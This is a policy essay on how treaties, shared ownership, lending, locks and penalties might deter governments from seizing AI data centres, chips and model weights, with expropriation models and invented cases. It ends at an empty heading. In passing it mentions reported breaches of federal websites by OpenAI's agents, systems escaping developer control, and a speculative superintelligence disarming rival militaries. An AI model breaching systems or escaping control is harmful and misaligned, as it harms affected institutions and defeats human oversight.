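# Deterring governments from seizing frontier AI assets: what international ownership, lending and other arrangements can do

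## What it means to seize frontier AI, and why some want to deter it

Frontier AI assets are the data centres, AI chips and model weights that companies use to build and run the most capable AI systems. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling to run them. AI chips are the specialised processors inside it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. All three are located in some country, whose government can send police to seize them. The stock of these assets is small, and a handful of governments can reach nearly all of it.

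Several arrangements might discourage a government from seizing frontier AI, including treaties, ownership shared among states, loans from multilateral development banks (banks that many states own and that lend for development, such as the World Bank), insurance, technical locks and the threat of outside penalties. The multilateral versions are untested on AI. As far as is publicly known, no frontier data centre, stock of chips or set of weights is protected by a stake held by several states or by a bank they jointly own. Evidence on whether these arrangements work comes mostly from mines, power plants, satellites and government debt, and it applies only partly to AI.

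### Where the assets lie and who owns them

An asset's host state is the state where the asset is located and whose police and courts can reach it. The United States is the host state of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China is the host state of Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, is the source for both centres. Epoch used customs records to work out where AI computing power has gone since 2022. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% was in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, with the remaining 18% or so spread across all other countries. An earlier Epoch count used a different method, measuring the performance of large chip clusters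 in May 2025, and found a broadly similar split, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

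The distribution of AI computing power across countries looks different by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the computing power in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

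According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A raid on one data center could therefore affect the site's owner, the cloud company that owns the chips, and the developer whose weights are stored there, and these three could be from different countries. Weights are the hardest of the three assets to tie to one location, because copies of the same file can be stored in several countries at once.

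Host states differ in what outsiders can threaten them with. A borrowing host is a developing country that depends on multilateral loans. A rich importing host needs no loans but buys its chips and models abroad. A developer's home state is a great power where the leading AI companies have their headquarters, most obviously the United States. By Epoch's figures, a deterrent that works only against borrowing hosts would cover part of that last 18%.

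### Forms of taking

Expropriation is a government's taking of property, with or without compensation. If a host state passed a law transferring a foreign cloud company's chips to a local firm, that would be expropriation even if the state paid the market price for them. Nationalisation is expropriation that puts the asset under state ownership. For example, a government might take over an entire AI developer, including its model weights, and run it as a public laboratory.

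Requisition is narrower, because the state takes only the temporary use of an asset, usually in an emergency, and the owner keeps the title. A defence ministry that ordered a data centre to run military models during a war, and then gave it back, would have requisitioned it. The distinction is clear enough for buildings and chips but doubtful for model weights, because the ministry can return the files and keep a copy.

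Creeping expropriation means taking the value or control of an asset in steps, without taking legal ownership. For example, a host state might wait until a foreign company has finished a data centre, then put a special tax on its electricity, then order it to reserve 40% of its capacity for public bodies, then refuse to renew its licence unless the company gives a state fund a free stake. Each step could pass for ordinary regulation on its own, but together they deprive the company of most of the data centre's value while leaving it the legal owner. Orders that restrict a model without changing who owns it are close to creeping expropriation. The US government issued some in 2026, including one that made the developer Anthropic temporarily cut off access to two of its models.

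### The American debate of 2025 and 2026

Seizure by a developer's home state began to seem less hypothetical in August 2025, when the US government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. The government converted $8.9 billion in federal support, which it had awarded Intel but not yet paid, into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

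This was formally a purchase, and Intel agreed to it. But CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that President Trump announced the deal days after calling on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, and that by Trump's account he proposed the 10% stake and Tan accepted. The government paid with money that Intel had already been counting on as grants. Whether the deal was an investment or an early step of creeping expropriation depends on whether Intel could realistically have refused, which outsiders cannot determine. Trump has since put the government's gain at about $60 billion, and he told Shontell (2026), in *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump*, that he regretted asking for only 10%.

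The idea of doing the same with AI developers came partly from the industry. Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary, in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*, cite an unnamed source who says that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, floated it with the administration in early 2025. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed something much larger, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-run investment fund, like those Norway and Alaska built from oil money. Under the bill, the top AI companies would pay a one-time 50% levy in their own shares. A seven-member commission would run the fund, which would make payments to the public as its holdings gained value. The government would also get votes, board seats and other powers over the companies. These details come from a Congressional Research Service report summarised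 in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The report also warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, presumably by arguing that a levy on half of a company's equity is a taking of property rather than a tax.

Trump responded within days that a partnership between the companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing". People in the industry had much smaller stakes in mind, of 1 to 5% according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI if Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta gave up a similar share. The talks were at a very early stage and any deal would need Congress, according to the summary in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake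 in Anthropic.

TIME (2026) interviewed Trump at the White House on 28 September and published the transcript on 1 October. He said he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories. Asked why the government had not taken shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, from the Italian outlet TGCOM24, he added that he often makes such deals and makes them for the country. He evidently regards taking a stake as different in kind from nationalisation. Sanders's bill suggests that they differ in degree, since a holder of half the shares, with votes and board seats, has a good deal of control.

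By late November attention had moved from the developers to their supplier, Nvidia. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in the company but worried about accusations of insider trading, and a day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December Semafor reported that senior officials took the idea seriously, although nobody had yet raised it with Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that Nvidia does not need government aid. This also limits the comparison with Intel, where Washington's leverage was federal money it had not yet paid out. Nvidia and the leading developers are not awaiting federal money on that scale, so the government would need other leverage to get their shares. It has some, since it already takes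 a cut of certain Nvidia chip sales and has held up the release of new models.

The federal portfolio is smaller than headlines suggest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted deals with 41 companies, of which 15 had closed, four had closed in part and 22 had only been announced, according to its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon express authority to buy more stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. By early December the government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. When Sanders proposed his bill, the Republican Congress was sceptical. The Republicans lost both chambers in November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), so the bill now has a better chance of a hearing. It would still need the signature of the president,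 who has so far spoken of partnership and never of taking half the shares.

### Whether anyone should want to deter it

One argument for deterrence is that if the United States nationalised the leading AI developers, it would exclude everyone who is not American, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) puts at 95.8% of humanity. In *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式*, the Chinese edition of a working paper, he proposes "open global investment", in which companies with shareholders from many countries would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) under government rules. He lists a lower risk of expropriation among the proposal's aims.

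The 95.8% figure counts people who could lose the chance to invest, not people who hold shares now. Most of them own no shares in anything. When Washington takes over a company, foreigners lose the chance to buy in and whatever influence foreign shareholders have on the board, and people with savings get far more from both than people without. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* sorts the objections to Bostrom's model into three: that it will not work, that it will not do enough even if it works, and that it will have bad side effects. Bostrom's general answer is to compare the model with other proposals that are politically possible now. That is a fair answer to the second objection but a weaker one to the first, because a promise not to expropriate is credible only if the government has a reason to keep it.

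A second argument is that seizing frontier AI could give one government unchecked power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes what the first project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be able to do within a short time: automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from catching up. A government that owned this project alone would have no rival at home or abroad. The essay calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on extremely fast progress. The argument also applies to private companies, since one with the same lead would be just as alarming and less accountable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* therefore proposes a joint project of several states with a monopoly on AGI, which would make it harder for the leading country to slide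 into dictatorship.

Another reason to deter seizure is that it could speed up the AI race between the United States and China. If the US government took over American laboratories, China would have reason to treat them as a weapons programme, speed up its own programme and take closer control of Chinese developers. Both sides would then have less time for safety work. This is plausible, but nobody can test it in advance. A race also does not require nationalisation. While the laboratories were entirely in private hands, Trump described his attitude towards regulation by telling TIME "we're winning against the world by a lot".

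The strongest argument against deterrence is democratic authority. If a technology is as dangerous as many of its makers say, voters who choose to take control of it have a better claim to decide than a board of directors, and a foreign arrangement that punishes their government for carrying out that choice is hard to defend to them. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey favoured making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. This shows that the wish for public ownership extends well beyond the left, although one survey question about a savings fund does not show that seven in ten want officials to run OpenAI.

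Security is another reason governments might seize frontier AI. When TIME asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, he replied that companies that let this happen could face unacceptable penalties. Governments can penalize a company without owning it, so to justify seizure on security grounds they have to show that fines, inspections and shutdown orders would come too late or that the company would evade them. That argument is reasonable for stolen weights or a system that has escaped control, but weak for most other harms.

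The claim on profits is the most popular and the oddest. Sanders argues that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must therefore benefit humanity, but his fund would pay Americans. His premise supports a claim by Bostrom's excluded majority at least as well as it supports an American levy.

Several critics warn that owning shares in AI companies would compromise the government as a regulator. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the state a financial reason to want the company bigger. Prospect suspects that Altman would find 5% a bargain if it protected him from regulation, and cites as a warning Norway, which invests its oil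 money worldwide and still licenses drilling in the Arctic. The Norwegian parallel is loose, because Norway's interest in drilling comes from the oil revenue and not from the fund's shares. But the concern about incentives doesn't depend on that parallel, and it weakens the democratic argument for small stakes in particular. A passive 5% brings in money, gives the public no say over what the company builds, and makes the government less inclined to use the regulatory powers it already has. Only a controlling stake provides authority over the company, and the argument about concentrated power warns against that kind of stake.

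So deterring all government interference would be a mistake. The defensible aim is to deter a government only from taking sole control of frontier assets, while leaving it free to tax them, inspect them and switch them off. Writing that distinction into a contract or treaty will be difficult. Intel's agreement, for example, is hard to classify because the company signed willingly, received $8.9 billion and kept its board, but it signed within weeks of the president demanding that its chief executive resign.

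## Judging when a government gains by seizing

The seizure test compares what a government would get by taking an asset with what it would give up. A government gains by seizing when

qV − E − F − P > T

V is the asset's value to the host state in normal operation, and q is the share of that value, from 0 to 1, that the state can still use after the seizure. E is the compensation the government expects to pay. F is the future finance and investment that the country loses because lenders and companies stop trusting it. P is the cost of the penalties that other governments or international bodies impose. T is what the state gets from tax, access to the asset and regulatory control while the owner stays in place. Everything except q is a sum of money, counted over the same years.

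V is the asset's value to the state, which may differ greatly from its market price. For a copper mine the two are close, because a government that wants copper can buy it. If the government had to pay the full market price for the mine, E would equal V and it could never gain by seizing. But a defence ministry might value a data centre at several times its market price if it could not get the computing power elsewhere, and the state would then gain by seizing it even after paying full compensation.

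E is what the government expects to pay, which can be much less than what it owes. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) cites an estimate that developing countries took about 20% of foreign investment, by value, without compensation between 1956 and 1972. Cuba accounts for most of that, according to *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990).

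Deterrents can also be sorted by which term in the test they change. E rises if a court can make the government pay, F rises if lenders would withdraw, and P rises with sanctions. Technical locks lower q. Giving the government a share of the revenue, or a right to use the asset, raises T.

### Where the test comes from

The oldest part is the obsolescing bargain, which Raymond Vernon described in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a company builds a plant, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the government offers good terms. Once the plant is built, the company cannot move it and has less leverage. *From the obsolescing bargain to the political bargaining model* (Eden, Lenway and colleagues, 2005) describes the company's assets at this stage as hostages, and the government can impose anything from higher taxes to complete expropriation.

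Vernon had foreign mines and oilfields in mind. In his last book, from 1998, he summed up host governments' attitude once a company had arrived as "What have you done for me lately?" Eden (2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*) reads the book as a sign that rich countries had begun to make similar demands of multinationals based there. Washington's treatment of Intel is closer to those demands than to the mining and oil cases.

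Eden and colleagues report that the idea explained the takings of mines and oilfields in the 1970s but did much worse for manufacturing and for rich host countries, where companies mostly kept their leverage. They add that most scholars of international business think the idea is no longer useful. Thomas and Worrall argue that it does apply to manufacturing, but their evidence is a mathematical model, while the doubts rest on many case studies. A data centre's building can't be moved, like a mine, but its owner has to keep bringing in new chips, much as a carmaker has to keep bringing in new designs. The company's leverage should therefore fall after each delivery and recover as the next one approaches.

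In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a foreign investor brings capital (buildings and equipment) and management (technical knowledge, organisation and access to overseas markets). The government can take the capital, but the managers leave and no other foreigners replace them. It expropriates if the output it can produce with its own managers (qV in the seizure test), less a penalty, is more than the income it gets by leaving the investor alone (T). Eaton and Gersovitz allow the penalty to include lost future investment. In the seizure test, that loss is a separate term, F, because different people impose F and P. Investors stay away out of self-interest, while a government that imposes sanctions usually loses something by doing so.

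In their model, a larger penalty for expropriation can make the host state richer when many investors compete, because investors who feel safe invest more. But when the investor is a monopolist, the penalty makes the host worse off. Frontier chips and models have few suppliers, so a developing country has some reason to suspect that it faces the monopoly case, and to ask for something in return before it agrees to a deterrent.

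Cole and English's *Direct Investment*, first published in 1991, added changing economic conditions. As the editor of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review* (1992) summarised the argument, a government expropriates when it believes that the extra consumption its people get today is worth more than the consumption they lose tomorrow. Part of that loss is F, the investment that no longer comes. Cole and English distinguish opportunistic governments, which seize when business is good because there is more to take, from desperate ones, which seize when business is bad because they need the money more.

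Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, show what decides between these motives. Let y be the output of a foreign-owned project and s the share of it that goes to foreigners. The government expropriates if

U(y) > U((1 − s)y) + prize

where U is utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome, and the prize is everything the country gains by honouring its contracts, such as future finance and good diplomatic relations. Suppose that foreigners get 40%. A government that values every dollar equally gains 40 by seizing when output is 100, and 80 when output is 200, so good times tempt it more. A government that fears poverty much more than it enjoys wealth may behave as if U were −1/c, where c is what the country consumes. Its gain from seizing is then about 0.67/y, which doubles when output halves, so bad times tempt it more.

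Economic models differ on whether a larger foreign investment is safer from seizure. In Eaton and Gersovitz's single-period model, the government seizes once foreign capital passes a certain level. Cole and English, who model long-lived capital in a country that suffers shocks, find that more investment makes expropriation less likely under assumptions they consider reasonable. The designer of an AI arrangement therefore cannot safely assume that a country with ten foreign data centres is a safer host than a country with one.

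### When governments have seized

The historical record fits opportunism better than desperation. Tomz and Wright compiled records of expropriations and of defaults on private foreign loans from 1929 to 2004. Governments defaulted most in the 1930s and the 1980s, when times were hard. They expropriated most in the 1970s, which were good years for many commodity exporters, although the expropriations began before prices soared. *Price or politics* (Duncan 2006), which covers only minerals in developing countries, found that expropriations coincided with price booms. It found no link with political or economic crises, except at independence.

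*Crisis and contract breach* (Jensen, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) argues, with statistical support, that governments expropriate less in a crisis because that is when frightening investors would hurt them most. Most business executives disagree. In a survey by the World Bank Group's insurer, cited in the paper, 66% said that a financial crisis raises the risk of expropriation and 10% said that it lowers it. The executives may be thinking of contract disputes, which do multiply in crises, or they may be wrong.

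If AI follows the pattern of minerals, the risk of seizure is highest during a boom. Deterrents that depend on a country's need for money would be weaker then, because a boom raises V and makes loans easier to do without. Minerals also have a quoted price, whereas the strategic value of a data centre is estimated by a government's own advisers, so a government could act on a boom that exists only in its forecasts.

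Tomz and Wright's data also bear on the size of F. Expropriations and defaults came in alternating waves. If seizing one company's property spoiled a country's relations with every investor and lender, the two would have come together, because a government that had decided to expropriate would have nothing more to lose by defaulting. One explanation is that the punishment is narrow, since bondholders don't much mind when a government seizes a mine. Another is that foreigners moved from direct investment to lending after the 1970s, so there was more debt to default on. Over the whole period, nearly 70% of countries either did both or did neither, which suggests that some governments are less trustworthy than others. The default data cover only private creditors, so they don't show how a multilateral development bank would react. Still, an estimate of F should count only the lenders and companies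 with a reason to leave, not the country's whole access to foreign money.

### Three invented cases

The hosts and figures below are invented. They show how the test works and which quantity decides each case.

| | Borrowing host ($ million) | Rich importing host ($ billion) | Developer's home state ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, value to the state | 500 | 20 | 2,000 |
| q, share still usable | 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.35 |
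| E, compensation | 100 | 1 | 500 |
| F, lost finance and investment | 20 or 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| P, penalties | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| T, gain without seizing | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| qV − E − F − P | 130 or −50 | 11.5 or 1.5 | 700 or 0 |
| Does it gain by seizing? | Yes, or no | Yes, or no | Yes, or no |

The borrowing host is considering seizing a foreign company's data centre. It could use half of the data centre's value, or $250 million, and would pay $100 million in compensation, leaving it with $150 million. It gets $100 million without seizing, so it refrains if the seizure would cost it more than $50 million in lost finance and investment, F. If only the cloud company leaves, F is $20 million and the government seizes. If its main lenders also withhold loans, F is $200 million and it does not. F counts lost loans at their value to the country, which is much less than their face value because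 the country would have had to repay them. For example, a government that loses a low-interest $1 billion loan and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate loses only the extra interest.

Lenders have no such leverage over the rich importing host. Its F is $0.5 billion, and doubling that would not change its decision. The decision depends on q, the share of the value the state can keep, and seizing is the better choice only if q is above 0.425. If the state can keep 80%, it gains $11.5 billion by seizing, compared with $4 billion by leaving the owner in place. If suppliers can cut off parts and software so that it keeps only 30%, it gains $1.5 billion by seizing and is better off leaving the owner in place. If q stayed at 0.8, other countries relying on sanctions alone would have to raise P from $3 billion to at least $10.5 billion to deter seizure.

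The developer's home state is considering a takeover of its leading AI companies. With qV at $1,400 billion, seizing them would leave the state $700 billion ahead after compensation, lost investment and penalties, compared with a T of $400 billion. Penalties from abroad would have to quadruple, from $100 billion to $400 billion, to bring the gain from seizing down to T. Halving q would remove that gain entirely. Raising T above $700 billion would also make seizing the worse option, but it means letting the government have more of what it wants without a seizure.

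T is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a deterrent. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists what the United States could already do to a private AI company: block its products, halt the development of more advanced models until they meet safety standards, and insist on vetting its technical staff. A government with these powers has less to gain from ownership. But Bostrom also wants the government to promise not to impose special punitive taxes on the company. That promise would lower T, because a government that cannot impose such taxes on an enormous profit has more reason to take the company that earns it. Raising T helps the owners only up to a point, because if they hand over most of the revenue and control to keep their title, they lose most of what a seizure would take.

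### One very large prize

F depends on repeated dealings, since the government behaves well now to get investment later. Thomas and Worrall point out that if a host and an investor met only once, or knew which deal was their last, the host "would certainly expropriate", and an investor who foresaw this would stay away. The best contract in their model therefore starts with little investment and delays the host's payments, so that the host always has more to look forward to. Companies also invest in stages. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. When it resumed the project, it planned to invest in six stages. A cloud company could likewise send chips to a foreign data centre in yearly batches.

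The value of the whole future relationship with investors sets a ceiling on this kind of threat. Suppose good relations with investors are worth $10 billion a year to a country, and its government discounts the future at 10% a year. The whole future relationship is then worth $10 billion ÷ 0.10, or $100 billion, today, and investors cannot cost the country more than that by staying away. A power plant is worth much less than $100 billion, so the threat can deter a government from seizing one. An AI system that gave its holder a decisive military or economic lead could be worth many times more. If V in the home state's case doubled to $4,000 billion, the usable value would rise by $1,400 billion, but the ceiling on F would not change.

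F might even fall. A government that expects the seized system to design its chips and run its factories needs foreign investors less. One that expects the system to disarm its rivals, as in Forethought's scenario of a first superintelligence project, would not worry much about sanctions either. A government could be wrong about both and still act on its beliefs. In these cases, measures that lower q or raise T should remain more effective than a threat to withdraw future business, because they don't depend on the government caring about its later relations with anyone.

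### Data centres, chips and weights as targets

A data centre can't move, which makes it the easiest of the three assets to seize. But it needs operators, spare parts, software and a lot of electricity. The host state usually controls the electricity and may be able to hire the operators, while the specialised parts come from abroad. Tomz and Wright make the general point that if a project needs continuing inputs from its foreign owner and the host cannot get them elsewhere, expropriation greatly reduces the project's value. Such a project has a low q. The same reasoning explains why the home state in the invented cases has a high q for such a large takeover. Eaton and Gersovitz assume that managers go home after a seizure, but most managers at an American laboratory already live in the United States. They could resign, but many would probably stay.

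Jensen and colleagues describe a seizure that went badly for the Philippine government, which in 2002 expropriated an international airport terminal partly owned by the German company Fraport. The country needed the terminal urgently, yet it stood unused for years while the government struggled to finish it and courts argued over whether the seizure was lawful. In 2013 the government was still having trouble finding foreign investors for a $12 billion infrastructure programme. A terminal can still be used after a long delay, but AI chips lose value while idle because newer ones overtake them. If the chips lost a third of their value each year, a two-year dispute would leave the state with chips worth 44% of their value when seized.

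Chips are also easier to move than buildings, so a state that can't run the seized data centre can move the chips to one it can run. But it can't make next year's chips unless it is one of the very few places with the factories. The supplier therefore keeps leverage over a host that wants to stay at the frontier, but has almost none over a host that wants the chips for one urgent purpose.

Weights differ from anything in the expropriation literature. A government that seizes a mine deprives the owner of it, but one that copies a file of weights leaves the owner with the original, and the owner may go on selling access to the model as before. Given enough chips and some engineers, q for that version of the model could be close to 1. Technical locks can make a copied file useless, but without them the owner can withhold little except the next version.

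Copying also weakens the other terms. An owner who still has the weights will find it hard to claim compensation for them, so E may be small. F and P depend on somebody noticing the seizure. The seizure of a building is public within hours, but officials could copy weights during an inspection and deny it for years. A settlement can't fully undo the taking either, because nobody can prove that the state has deleted its last copy. The main limit on the gain is that models become outdated. A model that leads the field this spring may be ordinary by next spring, and the people who would build its successor still work for the company.

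Unlocked weights in a working data centre are the worst combination to leave within reach of a host that has few chips of its own. Each asset makes the other more useful, so the V of the two together is higher than the sum of their separate values.

### What the test leaves out

The test describes a government that estimates its gains correctly and acts on them. The Philippine government evidently did not expect to own an empty terminal for years. A government that overrates its engineers might put q at 0.8 when it is really 0.3, and seize an asset that is of little use to it. A low q therefore deters seizure only if officials know about it beforehand, so a secret lock will not prevent a raid even though it protects the asset.

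Domestic politics can make a seizure worthwhile for a government even when it costs the country money. Thomas and Worrall list seizures in Cuba, Chile, Angola and Tanzania that followed revolution, regime change or independence, and in which politics mattered more than the balance of economic gains. But they also cite a study that found ideological mass expropriation in only a small minority of the countries that forced out foreign owners after 1960. Tomz and Wright note that nationalist feeling can make seizing foreign-owned natural resources rewarding in itself, and that governments may also want control for its own sake when assets have "special national or strategic significance". V could include these motives, but it is hard for outsiders to estimate how much a government values popularity and national pride. In the developer's home state, politics may instead discourage seizure, because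 owners there can vote, lobby and sue, which foreign investors mostly cannot do.

The people who decide whether to seize often don't bear the costs. Eaton and Gersovitz observe that a country whose government changes frequently may be unable to build a reputation, in which case the loss of future investment hardly matters to whoever is in office. For the borrowing host with F at 200, the test predicts that the government won't seize. But if the president expects to leave office soon and counts only a fifth of that loss, F falls to 40 for the president. That is below the break-even figure of 50, so the president seizes if the benefits arrive quickly.

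Panic has the largest effect on T. In the test, T is what the government keeps receiving if it does nothing. During a war, or after a report that a rival is about to steal the weights or that a system has escaped its developer's control, officials may believe that doing nothing will lead to disaster. They then see T as negative, and a seizure that loses money can still look like the better choice. Threats to F and P do little to deter a government in that state. It might accept a faster remedy than ownership, such as an agreed right to shut the system down within the hour, if one were already in place.

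## Checking what law and treaties protect

A company that loses a data centre to its host state would go first to that state's courts. If they failed it, it could bring an arbitration claim under an investment treaty and try to collect any award from the state's property abroad. Nearly all of these protections require the government to compensate the company but don't prevent the seizure. In the seizure test, they raise E, the compensation a government expects to pay, but only to the extent that the government believes it will eventually have to pay.

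### The host's own constitution

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The federal government may therefore take almost any property if it pays compensation. The "public use" condition rarely prevents a taking, since the Supreme Court accepted even private economic development as a public use in *Kelo v. New London* (2005). When the federal government takes land, it can gain title on the day it files the paperwork and deposits its own estimate of the price, leaving any dispute over the price until later.

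"Just compensation" usually means market value. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained in a 1910 case that courts measure it by what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained. If a data centre has a market price of $5 billion but is worth $15 billion to the Pentagon, a court applying this rule would order the government to pay $5 billion.

Model weights probably count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government's use or disclosure of them can be a taking, even though the owner still has the information. If officials copied a developer's weights, the developer could base a claim on that case, provided it could prove the copying and a loss.

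The separation of powers is the protection that has stopped a seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and the owners got their mills back. But this protects owners only against a president who acts alone, so it would not protect them against Senator Sanders's fund, which would rest on a statute.

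Owners can also win in court and receive no compensation. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded 79.9% of its shares in return. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the demand was illegal but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court then dismissed the shareholders' claim, ruling that it belonged to the company. A shareholder contesting the government's stake in Intel would have an even weaker case, because Intel agreed to it.

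Other constitutions differ more in how governments apply them than in what they say. Venezuela's constitution requires a final court judgment and fair compensation before an expropriation, but its government took over hundreds of businesses anyway. Britain has no written constitution to bind Parliament. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, and the shareholders received nothing.

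### Bostrom's case for property rights over treaties

Bostrom argues that foreigners who invest in an American AI company can rely more on the Fifth Amendment than on a treaty. Ratified treaties and federal statutes are both part of the supreme law of the United States, and when they conflict, American courts apply the later one. Congress can therefore override a treaty inside the country by passing a contrary law. The United States would still be in breach towards its treaty partners, but they would have no remedy in its courts. Courts will not apply some treaties at all until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, binds Congress, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

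Bostrom's best-known example of a broken treaty is the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux in 1868 and seized in 1876–77, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land, and the fund has grown to around $2 billion. The case supports Bostrom's ranking, since the Sioux won under the Fifth Amendment after the treaty had failed to protect their land. But it offers investors little reassurance, because the compensation came a century late and the land was not returned.

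In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Court held that Congress could not cancel the promise in the government's own bonds to pay bondholders in gold, but Perry got nothing because he had not shown any loss. Bostrom instead treats the case as a rare exception in which the Court let the government cancel that promise because Congress has power over the currency. Like the AIG case, the ruling suggests that the weak point of the constitutional protection is the remedy.

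Foreign ownership has a further weakness, which Bostrom acknowledges. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property in which a foreign state or citizen has an interest. The owner keeps the title but can't sell the property or collect its income, sometimes for decades, and courts have generally not treated a freeze as a taking. In wartime, the Trading with the Enemy Act lets the government take the title as well. Congress can also force a sale. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it.

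So Bostrom is probably right about a Norwegian pension fund in peacetime. But his model also opens share ownership to rival powers, in the hope that they will then race less hard, and for them the ranking matters little. If a Chinese fund owned a tenth of an American AI company, a president could freeze that stake by signing an order, in the kind of crisis the shareholding was meant to prevent.

### Investment treaties and their exceptions

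More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force. A typical one forbids each state to expropriate investors from the other, directly or by measures with the same effect, unless the state acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, and pays prompt and adequate compensation. Again, this mainly makes the state pay for what it takes. Importantly, the investor can also usually take the state to arbitration without asking its own government for help.

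Treaty protection for AI assets is patchy. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. An American cloud company can get around that by owning its data centre through a subsidiary in a country that does have one, such as the Netherlands, provided it does so early. In 2015 arbitrators dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia because the tobacco company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when the dispute was already foreseeable.

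Treaties offer investors even less protection against the United States government. No treaty lets investors from Britain, Germany or Japan bring an arbitration claim against the United States, which as of 2025 had never lost such a case. Bostrom suggests that an AI company might put some of its intellectual property in an overseas holding company, as oil and mining firms operating in unstable countries do. That might keep the property out of the government's reach, but a Dutch holding company would have no right to arbitrate against the United States either.

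Many treaties also exempt measures for a state's essential security. The wording decides how much protection is left:

- Under older treaties, such as the one between the United States and Argentina, the measure must be "necessary", and arbitrators judge whether it was.
- The model text that the United States has used since 2004 covers measures a state "considers necessary", which leaves the judgment largely to the state.
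- The US–Korea trade agreement goes furthest, with a footnote that obliges arbitrators to accept the exception once a state has invoked it.

When arbitrators do judge a government's security defence, they can disagree, as they did in a dispute over Indian satellites. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas use of a band of radio spectrum, saying it needed the band for the armed forces and other public purposes. Two groups of Devas's foreign shareholders brought separate claims. One tribunal decided that the security exception covered the 60% of the spectrum reserved for defence and that India owed compensation for the other 40%. The second tribunal rejected the security defence. A government that seized an AI data centre would have a stronger security argument than India had, because frontier models have undisputed military uses.

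### Arbitration and collecting the money

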